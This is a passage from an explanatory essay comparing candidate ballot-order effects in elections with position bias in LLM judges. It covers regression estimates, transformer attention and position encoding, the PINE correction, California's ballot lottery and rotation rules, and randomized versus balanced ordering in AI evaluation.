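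| Judge | Order term, factual answers | Published β, news summaries | Order term, news summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.08 | −0.11 | −0.22 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.84 | −0.57 | −1.14 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.05 | −2.35 | −4.70 |

Two of the judges behaved similarly on both tasks. DeepSeek-V4-Flash showed little or no order effect on either, and its range of plausible values for the summaries includes zero. GPT-4o-mini favoured the second answer on both. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed almost no order effect on the other task but overwhelmingly preferred the second summary. With its order term of −4.70, if two summaries were equally good and it did not call a tie, it would pick the second about 99 times in 100.

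That figure could be too small, because the method can understate a strong effect. When the researchers tested it on a simulated judge with a true β of 2.0, it returned 1.40.

BayesJudge also reports how often each judge changed its verdict after a swap, but the percentages are easy to misread. The figure of 83% for the second position for GPT-4o-mini is a share of the 329 pairs on which the verdict depended on order, not of all pairs. The swap table gives no overall total, so the last column below assumes 1,000 pairs, the number used in the main experiments.

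| Judge | Pairs on which the verdict depended on order | Chose the first position both times | Chose the second position both times | Second position both times, as a share of 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 142 | 38 | 68 | 7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 329 | 27 | 273 | 27% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 908 | 1 | 794 | 79% |

The two middle columns don't add up to the total because some verdicts changed in another way, presumably from a winner to a tie. On this reading, position decided the verdict on about three pairs in ten for GPT-4o-mini and about eight in ten for Claude Haiku 4.5.

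It is unclear why Claude Haiku 4.5 changed so much, because several things changed at once. The news summaries came with a source article, the prompt asked for a single letter, and the judge could declare a tie. The factual answers differed in content and length, and their quality varied by design. An evaluator who found this judge neutral on factual answers and assumed the same for news summaries would have been badly wrong.

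*DIAL* supports that caution with a third body of data, more than 410,000 judgments from 21 judges, all in both orders. The material came from three existing collections, the largest of which contains replies from Chatbot Arena. DIAL's coefficient enters the log-odds once, so it is already an order term and needs no doubling. The estimates varied widely in size, and some judges favoured the first reply while others favoured the second.

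The researchers also ranked the judges by how often their verdicts on Chatbot Arena replies changed when the order was swapped. Claude Haiku 4.5 was among the five most sensitive, along with Mistral-Small 3.2, GLM4-9B, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B and a version of Qwen3-30B without reasoning. The ranking doesn't show which position a judge prefers. But it does mean that Haiku, which looked neutral on factual answers, was strongly affected by order on two other kinds of text.

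### Did GPT-4o-mini reverse direction?

*The Coin Flip Judge?* reports that GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer. The model compared two answers to each of 29 questions, 50 times per question, and the first answer, labelled A, won the majority of trials on 21 questions. A result that lopsided would occur only about 2% of the time if A and B were equally likely to win. With a newer model, GPT-4.1-mini, A won the majority on 17 questions, which is well within the range of chance.

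The study defines "A" both as the answer shown first and as the answer written by GPT-4o-mini, with "B" written by the larger model GPT-4o. According to the methods section, the order was random in each trial. If so, the two definitions conflict, because GPT-4o-mini's answer can't have been first every time.

The results for individual questions don't settle whether A and B stand for positions or answers. On several questions GPT-4o-mini gave the same verdict in all 50 trials, usually A but in one case B. If the letters stand for positions, the judge ignored the content of those answers, yet preferred the first position on some questions and the second on another. If they stand for answers, it preferred the same answer wherever it appeared, and the 21 wins for A would show a preference for GPT-4o-mini's own writing and be no evidence about order.

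Abel Yagubyan acknowledges in the study that such self-preference may explain part of the result. Yet when the same judge scored the answers one at a time, the average gap between the two was only 0.19 on a ten-point scale. This is weak evidence against self-preference, since a judge that favours its own writing might score it higher. But most answers scored above nine, which left little room for a difference.

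The study therefore doesn't establish that GPT-4o-mini favours the first answer. Both studies that recorded its verdicts in each order found that it favoured the second. Claude Haiku 4.5 provides better evidence that the direction of a model's bias isn't fixed, because it had no clear preference on one task and an extreme one on another. JEV's preference also differed between its two political science tasks.

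### Modest primacy on ballots, strong effects either way in judges

Ballot and judge order effects can be compared roughly in log-odds. In an even two-way contest, a gap of 2.5 points corresponds to an order term of 0.05, and a gap of ten points to 0.20. Among the fifteen judges that compared factual answers, the median size of the order term, ignoring direction, was 0.95. Ballot averages reveal little about undecided voters, but they determine an election result, just as a judge's own order term determines what happens to a close pair.

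We can also use these numbers to work out how much better an option must be to overcome a bad position. With an order term of 0.20, the second-listed candidate needs enough support to win 55% of the vote on a neutral ballot in order to tie. The effect is much larger for DeepSeek-chat, where an answer shown first must be good enough to win 92% of neutral comparisons to have an even chance.

In both settings, an average can hide large differences. First place was worth about two points in New York's race for governor and much more in some of its local contests, while two judges given identical answers can differ by more than four units of log-odds. Exceptions to the main direction need different interpretations in the two settings. In New York, eight of the 79 contests failed to favour first place, but many of the local estimates were too noisy for their sign to mean much. DeepSeek-chat's preference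 for the second answer was measured over more than 4,000 comparisons, so noise can't explain it.

The direction is therefore fairly predictable in elections, where the candidate listed first is more likely to gain than to lose, even if the gain is too small to matter. Someone using an AI evaluator has no such rule, because the direction varies by model. Putting a new system's answers second to handicap them would help them if GPT-4o-mini were the judge and hurt them if GPT-5.1 were.

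## When order matters most, and why

Researchers have different explanations for why being listed first on a ballot helps a candidate. Each explanation predicts different moderators, which are circumstances that make the order effect larger or smaller.

### Why voters pick the first name

The most common explanation is satisficing, Herbert Simon's term for settling on an option that is good enough. A satisficing voter reads down the list and votes for the first candidate who meets a minimum standard, without considering the names below. This can be sensible if judging another candidate takes more effort than a slightly better choice is worth.

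Miller and Krosnick describe another process, in which voters search their memories for reasons to support each candidate. As voters tire and their short-term memory fills up, they think of fewer reasons for the later names. The same process can produce recency when a voter remembers only bad things about the candidates, because most of those thoughts will be about the first candidate, which helps the last.

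First place may also make a candidate more visible. If so, it should help most those candidates whom voters would otherwise overlook.

Meredith and Salant tested satisficing in California races with several seats. A voter with three votes who reads down the list can't run out of votes before reaching the second name, so satisficing predicts that the first two candidates will do equally well. But in 3,402 races with at least two winners and two losers, candidates listed first won 52.3% of the time and those listed second won 45.4%. Without an order effect, both figures would have been about 45.5%.

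Perhaps some voters didn't know they had several votes. Meredith and Salant examined 1,313 ballots from a school board election in which each voter had three votes. Among people who voted in that contest, about two-thirds used all three and a quarter used only one. They calculated that if every satisficing voter cast only one vote, the gap between second and third place would be about three-quarters of the gap between first and second, but it was only a fifth.

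Satisficing with a fixed standard therefore can't fully explain the advantage in these races. Across all 7,846 races in the study, candidates in the middle of the list did worst, winning about 2.5 percentage points less often than they would have without an order effect. This pattern fits the visibility explanation better, because both ends of a list stand out.

The fatigue explanation also has a problem. If tired voters rely more on order, the effect should grow towards the end of a long ballot, but Miller and Krosnick found the opposite in Ohio. After they controlled for party labels, news coverage and incumbents, the gap between being listed first and being listed last was about 1.8 points smaller in the last races on the ballot than in the earliest. They suggest that exhausted voters may have started choosing at random, which would hide the effect of fatigue.

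### Campaigns also react to the order

These explanations all concern voters, but candidates can respond to the order too. *How Campaigns Respond to Ballot Position* (Gulzar, Robinson and Ruiz, 2020) studied local council elections in Colombia, where each municipality draws lots for the rows of its ballot about three months before the vote. In 2015, party lists below the top row averaged 12.6% of the vote, and being in the top row added 0.9 percentage points. Lists in the top row also raised 12.5% more money and spent 12.3% more, mostly the candidates' own money.

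The difference in spending appeared only after the lottery, and only in open lists, where voters can choose an individual candidate. Within those lists, the leading candidates, who were already likely to win a seat, did not spend more, but the candidates below them did. The extra spending therefore looks like a calculated response by people whose chances had improved.

Gulzar and colleagues found that every 1,000 pesos spent per registered voter was associated with 3.1 more points of vote share. Lists in the top row spent 82 pesos more per voter, which would account for about 0.25 points of their 0.9-point advantage. This estimate is rough because popular lists may find it easier to raise money, but some of what researchers call a ballot order effect may come from ordinary campaigning. AI evaluation has no equivalent, because the answers are already written when the evaluator orders them.

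### What voters know about the candidates

If voters rely on ballot order when they know little about the candidates, order should matter less when they have other information. In Ohio, the advantage of being listed first rather than last was 1.3 points larger in races without party labels. It was 1.6 points smaller in the races with the most newspaper coverage than in those with the least. The advantage was also smaller in races with an incumbent, but by only 0.3 points, which could be chance.

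Miller and Krosnick also compared five contests that were on the ballot in all three of their counties. The average effect was 3.7 points in Franklin County, 1.7 in Hamilton and 1.1 in Cuyahoga. Exit polls showed that voters in the region around Franklin had the least education. But three counties are too few to establish a pattern, and Franklin also used different voting equipment.

*Moderators of Candidate Name-Order Effects in Elections* provides more direct evidence from an experiment. Participants in a national online survey read about the policies of two invented candidates and then voted, with the names listed in different orders. Order had a stronger effect when participants had less information. No campaign could react to the order, so the effect must have come from the participants.

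King and Leigh (2009), in *Are Ballot Order Effects Heterogeneous?*, examined 1,187 contests in Australian federal elections from 1984 to 2004. Being listed first helped candidates more in areas with younger voters and lower English fluency. This is consistent with voters relying on ballot order when they lack information, but area-level results can't show which residents did so.

The Australian effect also depended on the candidate's sex. New Matilda's *Led by Donkeys* (2006) estimated that one in 70 voters, about 160,000 people in 2004, would choose the first name on the ballot, but only if it belonged to a man. Neither satisficing nor fatigue alone predicts this, because a woman's name takes no more effort to read than a man's.

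### Who gains from first place in California

*Alphabet Soup* (Freeder, de Benedictis-Kessner and Bernhard, 2025) tested these moderators on 29,076 California local elections from 1995 to 2021, none of which had party labels on the ballot. The figures come from an October 2025 draft; the journal *Political Behavior* published the paper in April 2026.

Being listed first raised a candidate's vote share by 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points and the chance of winning by 4.7 to 5.8 points. Among non-incumbents, it added 1.9 points to the vote share of non-white candidates and 1.2 to that of white candidates, a difference that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.008). It raised the chance of winning by almost nine points for non-white women but by just under 2.5 for white men.

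The researchers used software to infer each candidate's race and gender, mostly from the name, so some classifications will be wrong. Because California's lottery randomized ballot position but not race, the results show how much each group gained without explaining why the gains differed. Non-white candidates may have had less money and press coverage, and therefore more to gain from visibility. But Freeder and colleagues expected women to benefit more for the same reason, and women's gain of 1.5 points was barely above men's 1.3.

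The benefit of being listed first also varied with local politics. In the least Democratic counties, non-white candidates gained about three points from first place and white candidates about one, while in the most Democratic counties the two groups gained about the same. First place may offset prejudice among conservative voters. But non-white candidates also gained more in counties with many Hispanic residents, where some voters may have noticed a name from their own community. County results can't distinguish between these explanations.

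Being listed first was worth 1.5 points in presidential years, 1.4 at midterms and 1.1 in elections held at other times. A larger effect in presidential years would make sense, because people who turn out to choose a president may know little about the school board. But the difference between the highest and lowest figures could be chance (p = 0.12), and Meredith and Salant found no significant effect of timing either. The racial difference appeared only in presidential and midterm elections, but it was mainly among women in presidential elections and among men at midterms, a switch that no obvious theory predicts.

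Freeder and colleagues expected order to matter more in crowded races, but their appendix shows similar gains in races of every size. Meredith and Salant found average gains of 1.5 points with three or four candidates and 3.4 points with five to nine. They multiplied vote shares by the number of seats, which may explain part of the disagreement. The same gain is also proportionally larger in a crowded race, where candidates tend to have smaller vote shares. A gain of 1.4 points adds 3% to the votes of a candidate with a 45% share and 9% to those of a candidate with a 15% share.

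Among incumbents, the gain from first place did not clearly differ by race. Meredith and Salant found that first place raised incumbents' chances of winning by 2.0 percentage points more than other candidates'. This is compatible with the weaker effects in Ohio races with incumbents. Order may move fewer votes when a candidate's name is familiar, but those votes may matter more to a candidate who is close to winning.

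### How order enters a language model

An LLM doesn't tire or stop halfway through a prompt, so its order effects need another explanation. *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) traces them to two parts of the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models.

A transformer divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. It then updates these lists in many layers. In each layer, a calculation called attention determines how much information each token takes from the others. The model computes a query, a key and a value for every token. The better the query of token *i* matches the key of token *j*, the more of *j*'s value goes into *i*:

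weight of *j* for *i* ∝ exp(*q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ / √*d*)

Here *q* is the query, *k* is the key and *d* is the number of entries in each.

Most language models use causal attention, which lets a token draw only on itself and earlier tokens. If a judge's prompt shows the sunny-window answer about basil before the flower-bud answer, the model can use the sunny-window answer when processing the flower-bud answer, but not the other way round. Swapping the answers reverses this, so the judge bases its verdict on different representations of the same two texts.

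The other source of order effects is position encoding, which gives the model each token's position. The most popular method, rotary position embedding, rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position. How well a query and key match then depends partly on the distance between them, and the match tends to weaken as that distance grows. This favours the second answer, which is closer to the verdict.

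Wang and colleagues argue that causal attention tends to have the opposite effect, favouring earlier text. They gave a model 20 documents, one of which contained the answer to a question, and compared its results with and without attention between documents. The results broadly fit both tendencies, and differences in their relative strength could explain why some judges favour the first answer and others the second.

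But a model's design alone can't determine which position it favors. On a test with known better answers, Qwen 1.5's 4-billion-parameter model was right 29.5% of the time when the better answer came first and 76.6% when it came second. The 110-billion-parameter version was right 87.2% of the time when the better answer came first and 75.7% when it came second. The two models share the same basic design, so what each one learned in training must also affect which position it favors.

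### PINE: making the order irrelevant

Wang and colleagues' method, PINE (position-invariant inference), changes both parts of the calculation without retraining the model. First, it lets the model use each answer when processing the other, whichever appears earlier. The words within each answer keep their order so that the text stays intelligible.

PINE then replaces the positions from the prompt. When the model processes one answer, PINE treats that answer as the last one. When the model writes its verdict, PINE uses attention without position encoding to measure each answer's relevance, and places the more relevant answer closer to the verdict. It divides each relevance score by the answer's length because, in early trials without this step, the method replaced position bias with length bias. Wang and colleagues prove that if every layer uses these rules, swapping the answers can't change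 the output.

A judge can ignore order and still be wrong, so the researchers also measured accuracy on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs in which the better answer is known. The table shows results for its reasoning questions, where PINE helped most. Each average is calculated from the two columns before it.

| Judge | Better answer first | Better answer second | Average of the two | Reported for shuffled order | With PINE |
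|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 80.3% | 66.0% | 73.2% | 65.3% | 73.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 87.8% | 80.3% | 84.1% | 78.9% | 87.6% |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | 78.3% | 73.6% | 76.0% | 66.8% | 76.7% |
| Qwen 1.5 110B | 90.0% | 73.0% | 81.5% | 78.0% | 86.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 93.7% | 76.0% | 84.9% | 85.5% | 91.3% |

Wang and colleagues compare PINE with shuffled order and report gains of 8 to 10 points in most cases. But if chance decides the order of each pair, accuracy should be close to the average of the two fixed orders. For four of these five judges, the shuffled result is well below that average, and for Llama 3 8B and Qwen 1.5 32B it is below both fixed orders. Chance is unlikely to explain gaps of eight or nine points. PINE's gain over the average of the fixed orders ranges from less than one point for those two models to about six for Qwen 2.5 72B.

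Across all of RewardBench, the reported gains were smaller, at one to two points for most of the larger models, and Qwen 1.5 72B lost about one point. PINE also roughly doubled the time per judgment. It requires access to the model's internal calculations, so customers who use a closed model through its developer's servers can't apply it.

### When an AI judge depends on order

Shi and colleagues looked for moderators of position bias in AI judges using stepwise regression, which adds and removes predictors and keeps those that improve the fit enough to justify the added complexity. The identity of the judge, the model that wrote the answers, the type of task and the gap in quality all helped predict position consistency. The lengths of the question, the answers and the whole prompt made little or no difference.

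Consistency depended most clearly on the quality gap between the two models being compared. Shi and colleagues compared each model with a fixed opponent and counted a win when the judge chose the model's answer in both orders. They counted half a win for a tie or a verdict that changed with the order. The quality gap is the distance between the resulting win rate and 50%. For every judge, consistency rose as this gap widened.

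Part of that relationship is built into the measure. Let *w* and *l* be the shares of pairs that a model wins and loses in both orders. Its win rate is *w* + ½(1 − *w* − *l*), so:

quality gap = ½|*w* − *l*| ≤ ½(*w* + *l*) ≤ ½ × position consistency

A model with a 90% win rate has a quality gap of 0.4, so the judge's consistency must be at least 80%. A judge that always picks the first answer, however, produces a gap of zero even between an excellent model and a terrible one. A small measured gap can therefore result from position bias as well as cause it. It is still plausible that close pairs are more sensitive to order, because the Bradley–Terry model with an order term predicts it, but a fair test needs a measure of quality that doesn't come from the same verdicts.

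Position bias varied with both the judge and the test. Llama 4 Scout had a position consistency of 79% on MT-Bench but only 12% on DevBench, a set of software-development tasks, where it nearly always favoured the second answer. GPT-4 had almost no preference on MT-Bench and a slight one for the first answer on DevBench. Only one of the two tests let judges declare a tie, so the type of task may not explain the whole difference.

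Adding a third answer made judges less consistent. On MT-Bench, GPT-4o's consistency fell from 76% to 68% and GPT-3.5's from 70% to 34%. Some decline is unavoidable, since a random judge would be consistent on half of the pairs but only a ninth of the sets of three. GPT-3.5's decline resembles what satisficing predicts for a crowded ballot, but the model had processed all three answers before choosing.

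### Does a judge resemble an uninformed voter?

In both elections and AI evaluation, order matters most when the options are hard to tell apart. This can happen because the options are similar or because the person or model choosing can't detect how they differ.

Suppose one candidate for county treasurer is honest and the other has stolen public money. The difference is enormous, but a voter who recognises neither name can't use it. The two basil answers are the opposite case, since the judge has both texts in full and they are about equally good. Low information, which is the voter's problem, is therefore a different moderator from a small quality gap, which is the judge's.

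Some judges do resemble uninformed voters. In RewardBench's reasoning questions, one answer is better by a known standard, yet Qwen 1.5 110B was 17 points less accurate when that answer came second. The judge had all the text it needed but could not reliably tell good reasoning from bad. This is more serious than a choice between two equally good answers, where picking either does little harm to that one comparison. When a judge misses an error, order may decide whether the wrong answer wins.

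Better information could reduce an order effect by making people pay less attention to position, or by making the difference between the options so clear that position rarely decides the choice. Researchers can't easily tell from election results which of these happened. AI judges provide evidence for the second, since GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 found every correct factual answer despite their strong position bias.

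The causes also differ. A voter can stop reading, skip a contest or grow tired, while a transformer processes every token of both answers. The visibility explanation for ballots concerns what voters notice, whereas "attention" in a transformer is a calculation that can favour either end of the prompt. This helps explain why recency is common among judges and rare on ballots. Evidence about what reduces order effects in voters, such as party labels, therefore can't show what will work for a judge.

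### When first place is worth more to some than to others

The simplest correction for an order effect subtracts the same amount from every candidate listed first, which can fail when some candidates gain more from first place than others, as in the California results. Subtracting 1.4 points from each would leave non-white candidates, who gained 1.9 points, with an advantage of 0.5, and would take 0.2 points too many from white candidates, who gained 1.2.

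Stronger candidates can also gain more from being listed first than weaker ones. Meredith and Salant ranked the candidates in each ballot position by vote share and compared those with the same rank. In races with five or more candidates, being listed first added 2.5 points near the bottom of the ranking and 4.4 near the top. With three or four candidates, the gain was about the same at every rank.

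Whether two order effects are equal also depends on the scale used to measure them. Ho and Imai found that in primaries, being listed first usually gained major-party candidates one to three percentage points, while minor-party candidates could double their share. Going from 1% to 2% is a smaller gain in points than going from 50% to 52%, but it is almost nine times as large in log-odds (0.70 against 0.08). Assuming an equal gain in points therefore leads to a different correction from assuming an equal gain in log-odds.

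An AI judge poses the same problem if its order effect appears only when, for example, one answer includes citations. A single order term would then be too small for those pairs and too large for the rest. A lottery doesn't make the effects equal either. It gives every candidate the same chance of being listed first, but in California, non-white candidates lost more votes than white candidates when they weren't listed first.

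## Random order: one draw or many

Random order can give options an equal chance or equal treatment. An equal chance means that, before the draw, every option is equally likely to get the better position. Equal treatment means that every option gets the better position equally often. If officials toss a coin to order two candidates and print that order on every ballot, both candidates have an equal chance of being listed first, but every voter sees the same candidate first.

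California provides good evidence on the difference, because it uses a single draw for local contests and a draw followed by rotation for statewide ones.

### The case that led to the lottery

Until the 1970s, Santa Monica's ballots listed incumbent city council members above their challengers. Two challengers, Renee Gould and Richard Palmer, sued over the 1973 election. In similar cases shortly before, the California Supreme Court had refused to assume that ballot position brings votes, so Gould and Palmer had to prove at trial that it does.

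The city objected that their experts had never studied a Santa Monica election. The experts explained that such a study would have been of little use because the city had never rotated names. The trial judge accepted their evidence from other places and ordered a draw because there was too little time left to print rotated ballots.

In *Gould v. Grubb*, Tobriner (1975) upheld that decision for a unanimous state Supreme Court. He reasoned that a rule reserving the best positions for incumbents dilutes the votes of everyone who supports someone else, so the city needed a compelling reason for it. The city said the rule helped voters find the incumbents, but a label beside their names would do that too. He found no compelling reason for alphabetical order either.

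Tobriner called rotation "the most equitable system" but did not require it. He accepted a lottery because it does not "continually work a disadvantage upon a fixed class of candidates", which is a standard of equal chance. But a lottery doesn't prevent one of the harms he described, that a candidate with fewer deliberate supporters could win a close race on the votes of people who simply marked a name near the top. It only ensures that nobody knows in advance which candidate will benefit.

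### Drawing the alphabet

The legislature responded by introducing a random drawing of the alphabet. Under the California Elections Code's *Section 13112* (2015), officials put each letter in an identical opaque capsule, shake the capsules in a container and take them out one at a time. The order drawn replaces the usual alphabetical order and applies to every letter of a candidate's name. In one drawing published by the California Secretary of State, R came 21st and M came 25th. Carlson would therefore be listed before Campbell, because the names first differ at the third letter.

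Drawing letters instead of candidates treats every letter equally but favours candidates whose initial nobody else in the race shares. Suppose Adams, Campbell and Carlson are running for one seat. A and C are equally likely to be drawn first, so Adams has a 50% chance of heading the list, while Campbell and Carlson have 25% each. Drawing the candidates themselves would give each a one-in-three chance.

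An equal chance also depends on an honest draw. Ho and Imai tested 23 of California's alphabets and found no sign of manipulation. In Russia's regional elections of March 2007, a supposedly random draw put the party United Russia first in eight of 14 regions, when about two would be expected by chance. Meredith and Salant calculated that a fair draw would produce a result like that less than once in 2,000 times.

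### One order for a whole contest

In California's city council and school board elections, every voter in a contest sees the same order, so the votes in one contest can't show how much being listed first helped a candidate. This was the problem in Santa Monica. But because of the lottery, candidates in each position should be about equally strong on average across many contests, so their results can be compared. Meredith and Salant checked this with incumbents, who made up 35.0% of the candidates in first place, close to the expected 34.2%.

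Candidates listed first won 55.1% of the 7,846 races, compared with an expected 50.3%. The difference of 4.8 percentage points is an estimate of how often being listed first decided who won a seat. A second method, which accounted for incumbency and the type of race, gave 4.4 points. Meredith and Salant therefore concluded that the first-listed candidate won because of ballot position in between 4% and 5% of contests, or roughly 310 to 390 of the races they studied.

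Order could have decided more contests than estimated. The estimate is a net figure, so any candidate who lost because they were listed first would cancel out one who won for that reason. It also leaves out contests where order changed the result only among candidates lower on the list.

Being listed first sometimes decides an election, but nobody can tell which elections those are. A losing candidate can know that the draw was fair and never learn whether it changed the result. Luck in the draw may even out for someone who runs many times, but each election still gives the seat to one person for a full term.

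The lottery may have put weaker candidates into office, though Meredith and Salant call the evidence only suggestive. Winners listed first were 1.4 percentage points more likely than other winners to lose at the next election, and 2.9 points more likely in races with at least two winners and two losers. But they were also slightly more likely to appear in the next race, which offsets much of that difference.

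### One draw followed by rotation

For statewide offices, California lists candidates by the drawn alphabet only in the first of its 80 Assembly districts. In each following district, the top name moves to the bottom and the others move up one place, according to the California Secretary of State. Candidates for the state legislature don't rotate.

Rotation puts each candidate first in nearly the same number of districts. But the state numbers the districts from north to south, and they differ politically, so one candidate may be first in more favorable districts than another.

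Ho and Imai estimated the effect of being listed first by taking a candidate's average vote share in the districts where the candidate was first and subtracting the average in the other districts. Averaged over all possible draws, this estimate is correct. But each election has only one draw, and the order in District 1 determines the order in the other 79 districts.

A candidate in a seven-way race can therefore be listed first in only one of seven sets of districts. The first set is Districts 1, 8, 15 and so on, the second is Districts 2, 9, 16 and so on, and the last starts with District 7. Even if order has no effect, the candidate's average vote must be highest in one of these sets, and if all seven are equally likely, the draw has a 14% chance of picking it. So without further assumptions, no result for one candidate in one such race can be significant at the usual 5% level. An ordinary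 regression treats the districts as 80 separate draws, which makes the result look much more certain than it is.

This helps explain George W. Bush's nine-point gain in 2000. Ho and Imai found that Republican registration varied with Bush's ballot position in almost the same way as his vote. Voters had registered before the election, so ballot order can't have affected registration. The districts where the draw put him first were more Republican than those where it put him last. When Ho and Imai compared first place with all six other positions, the gain fell to about one point and was not significant. The original comparison of first with last would also imply that Al Gore lost 4.5 points by being listed first.

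The 2003 election to recall California's governor shows how unequal treatment can be after a fair draw. It had 135 candidates and 80 districts, so at least 55 candidates were not listed first in any district. Many counties needed several pages to list all the names. A candidate named Robinson came first in the draw, but dropped to last place in the second district and moved up only one place in each district after that. Of the 121 areas with multi-page ballots, Robinson was on the first page in six, while Arnold Schwarzenegger, who started in 74th place, was on the first page in 38.

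In *Randomization Inference With Natural Experiments*, Ho and Imai simulated the actual lottery. They assumed that the page had no effect, so every candidate would have received the same votes in each area wherever the name appeared. A computer then drew 10,000 new alphabets, rotated the names according to the state's rules, and recalculated the gap between each candidate's vote on the first page and on later pages. If few simulated gaps were as large as the real one, chance was an unlikely explanation.

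For 59 of the 135 candidates, fewer than 10% of the simulated gaps were as large as the observed one, while chance alone would produce about 14 such candidates. All 59 were minor candidates. For Schwarzenegger, an ordinary regression gave a 90% confidence interval from a gain of 1.1 points to a gain of 9.6. The lottery-based method gave an interval from a loss of 23.7 points to a gain of 19.9, so the votes alone gave almost no information about the effect on him. Adjusting for each area's population and party registration narrowed this interval to between a loss of 6.4 points and a gain of 6.9.

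More draws give more information. In their study of elections from 1978 to 2002, Ho and Imai pooled 473 candidates and adapted a method designed for surveys that pick a random starting point and then take every *n*th person. The table shows the average gain from first place in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the study's standard errors, in brackets. For party primaries, the gain is a share of that party's vote.

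| Candidates | General elections | Primaries |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic | 0.1 (−0.9 to 1.0) | 1.9 (1.3 to 2.5) |
| Republican | −0.1 (−1.1 to 1.0) | 2.2 (1.3 to 3.1) |
| American Independent | 0.2 (0.1 to 0.2) | 2.3 (2.0 to 2.6) |
| Green | 0.6 (0.2 to 0.9) | 3.2 (0.9 to 5.4) |
| Libertarian | 0.2 (0.2 to 0.3) | 6.6 (3.8 to 9.4) |
| Natural Law | 0.3 (0.2 to 0.4) | 0.4 (0.2 to 0.6) |
| Peace and Freedom | 0.3 (0.2 to 0.3) | 6.3 (5.3 to 7.3) |
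| Reform | 0.3 (0.1 to 0.4) | 4.1 (1.1 to 7.2) |
| Nonpartisan | 2.0 (1.4 to 2.5) | 3.4 (1.9 to 5.0) |

The data rule out an average gain much above one point for the two major parties in general elections, but not a smaller gain. Minor parties gained only a fraction of a point, but that can be large relative to their total vote. Four of the seven presidential candidates in 2000 received 0.4% of the vote or less. The nonpartisan figures come from a single office, the state superintendent of education, so they can't show whether the lack of party labels or the job's low profile made order matter more.

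In primaries, being listed first helped candidates of every party. Ho and Imai report that in seven of 59 primaries, the runner-up's estimated gain from being listed first may have exceeded the winner's margin, although their chart's caption gives the number as four. As in New York, the names had rotated, so this count doesn't show how often ballot order decided the winner.

### A coin toss for every comparison

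An AI evaluator can toss a coin before each comparison to decide which answer the judge sees first. This is like holding a separate lottery for every voter to set the ballot order. It gives both answers an equal chance of going first, and over thousands of comparisons it also comes close to treating the competing systems equally, because each goes first about half the time.

Random order also makes a judge's overall lean easy to see. *PerSo* (2026) asked 15 models to choose between two people trying to persuade someone, and randomized their order. Neither position had better options on average, so a model with no lean should pick the first about half the time. Twelve of the models picked the first 45% to 58% of the time, while Gemma-27B and two DeepSeek models picked the second 60% to 65.5% of the time. The same measure didn't work for the human participants, because the correct answer came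 second in most of the examples they saw.

Using one fixed order for a whole benchmark is more like an unrandomized ballot. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), a study of how much judges' verdicts vary on leaderboards, showed a reference answer first and the answer under test second in every comparison of its main experiment. Santa Monica's ballot had the same arrangement, with the incumbent in the reference answer's position. The study acknowledges that any position preference "would not average out" and could change the win rates. The ranking of the tested systems is safer because they all appeared second. If the order effect is the same for each system, it raises or lowers all their win rates without changing which system is best.

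To compare the designs, suppose that systems A and B always give equally good answers, and that a judge picks the first answer 80.5% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6's order term for factual answers implies this rate, which is close to the 77.8% that *Who Judges Matters* reports for a panel of judges. The table shows what would happen if an evaluator repeated a study of 1,000 comparisons many times. The last column is the standard deviation, which measures how far one study's result typically lies from the average.

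| How the evaluator sets the order | A's average win rate | Typical variation |
|---|---|---|
| A always first | 80.5% | 1.3 points |
| One coin toss for the whole study | 50% | 30.5 points |
| A coin toss for each comparison | 50% | 1.6 points |
| A first in exactly half the comparisons | 50% | 1.3 points |

If one coin toss sets the order for the whole study, A has an equal chance of going first, and its win rate averaged across the two possible tosses is correct. But any single study will report either about 80.5% or about 19.5%, however many comparisons it includes. A candidate in a California council race faces the same situation. Tossing a coin for each comparison solves the problem because lucky and unlucky tosses mostly cancel within the same study.

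### How much exact balance saves

Separate coin tosses still leave some imbalance. In 100 comparisons, A could come first 60 times, which would raise its expected win rate to 56%. In 10,000 comparisons, A will usually come first 49% to 51% of the time, which keeps the error to about half a percentage point at most.

An evaluator can avoid this by putting A first in exactly half the comparisons. The saving follows from the variance, which for a result that is either a win or a loss equals the chance of winning multiplied by the chance of losing. With random order, A wins half the time overall:

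variance per comparison = 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

With exact balance, the evaluator fixes the number of comparisons in each order, so the coin adds no variation. A's chance of winning is 80.5% in one half of the comparisons and 19.5% in the other, and both halves have the same variance:

variance per comparison = 0.805 × 0.195 ≈ 0.157

The number of comparisons needed for a given precision is proportional to the variance, so reducing the variance from 0.25 to 0.157 reduces the number of comparisons by about 37%. Estimating A's win rate with a standard error of two points takes 625 comparisons with random order and 394 with exact balance. This assumes that the verdicts are independent, as they would be if each comparison used a different pair of answers.

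For equally good answers, the proportion saved is the square of the gap between the two positions' win rates. A gap of 61 percentage points gives 0.61², or 37%. The saving therefore depends heavily on the judge, as the order terms reported earlier show.

| Judge and task | Chance that the first answer wins | Comparisons saved |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4, factual answers | 58% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, factual answers | 80.5% | 37% |
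| DeepSeek-chat, factual answers | 8% | 69% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, news summaries | 1% | 96% |

Ballot effects are so small that the saving would be negligible. It would be less than 4% even for a gap of 19.4 points, the largest in the Texas study. The saving also shrinks when one answer is clearly better, because order then changes fewer verdicts.

Exact balance may therefore add little to random order. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* compared the two methods for ordering the score options in a judge's instructions and, in ten of 12 tests, detected no difference in how well the scores matched human ratings. Some judges may hardly need either method. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found no position bias in any of the LLM judges from 2026 that it tested, but found it in every typed decision model, which evaluators can use in place of an LLM judge. Claude Opus 4.8's strong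 preference for the first factual answer suggests that the finding for LLM judges may not hold for every task.

Random order works without any estimate of the bias. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a test of judges in several languages, the average preference for the first answer was more than twice as strong in English, Norwegian and Spanish as in Hindi, Yoruba and French. An evaluator who tosses a coin to set the order of each comparison doesn't need to know this, because each system will come first about half the time in every language.

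### The single verdict

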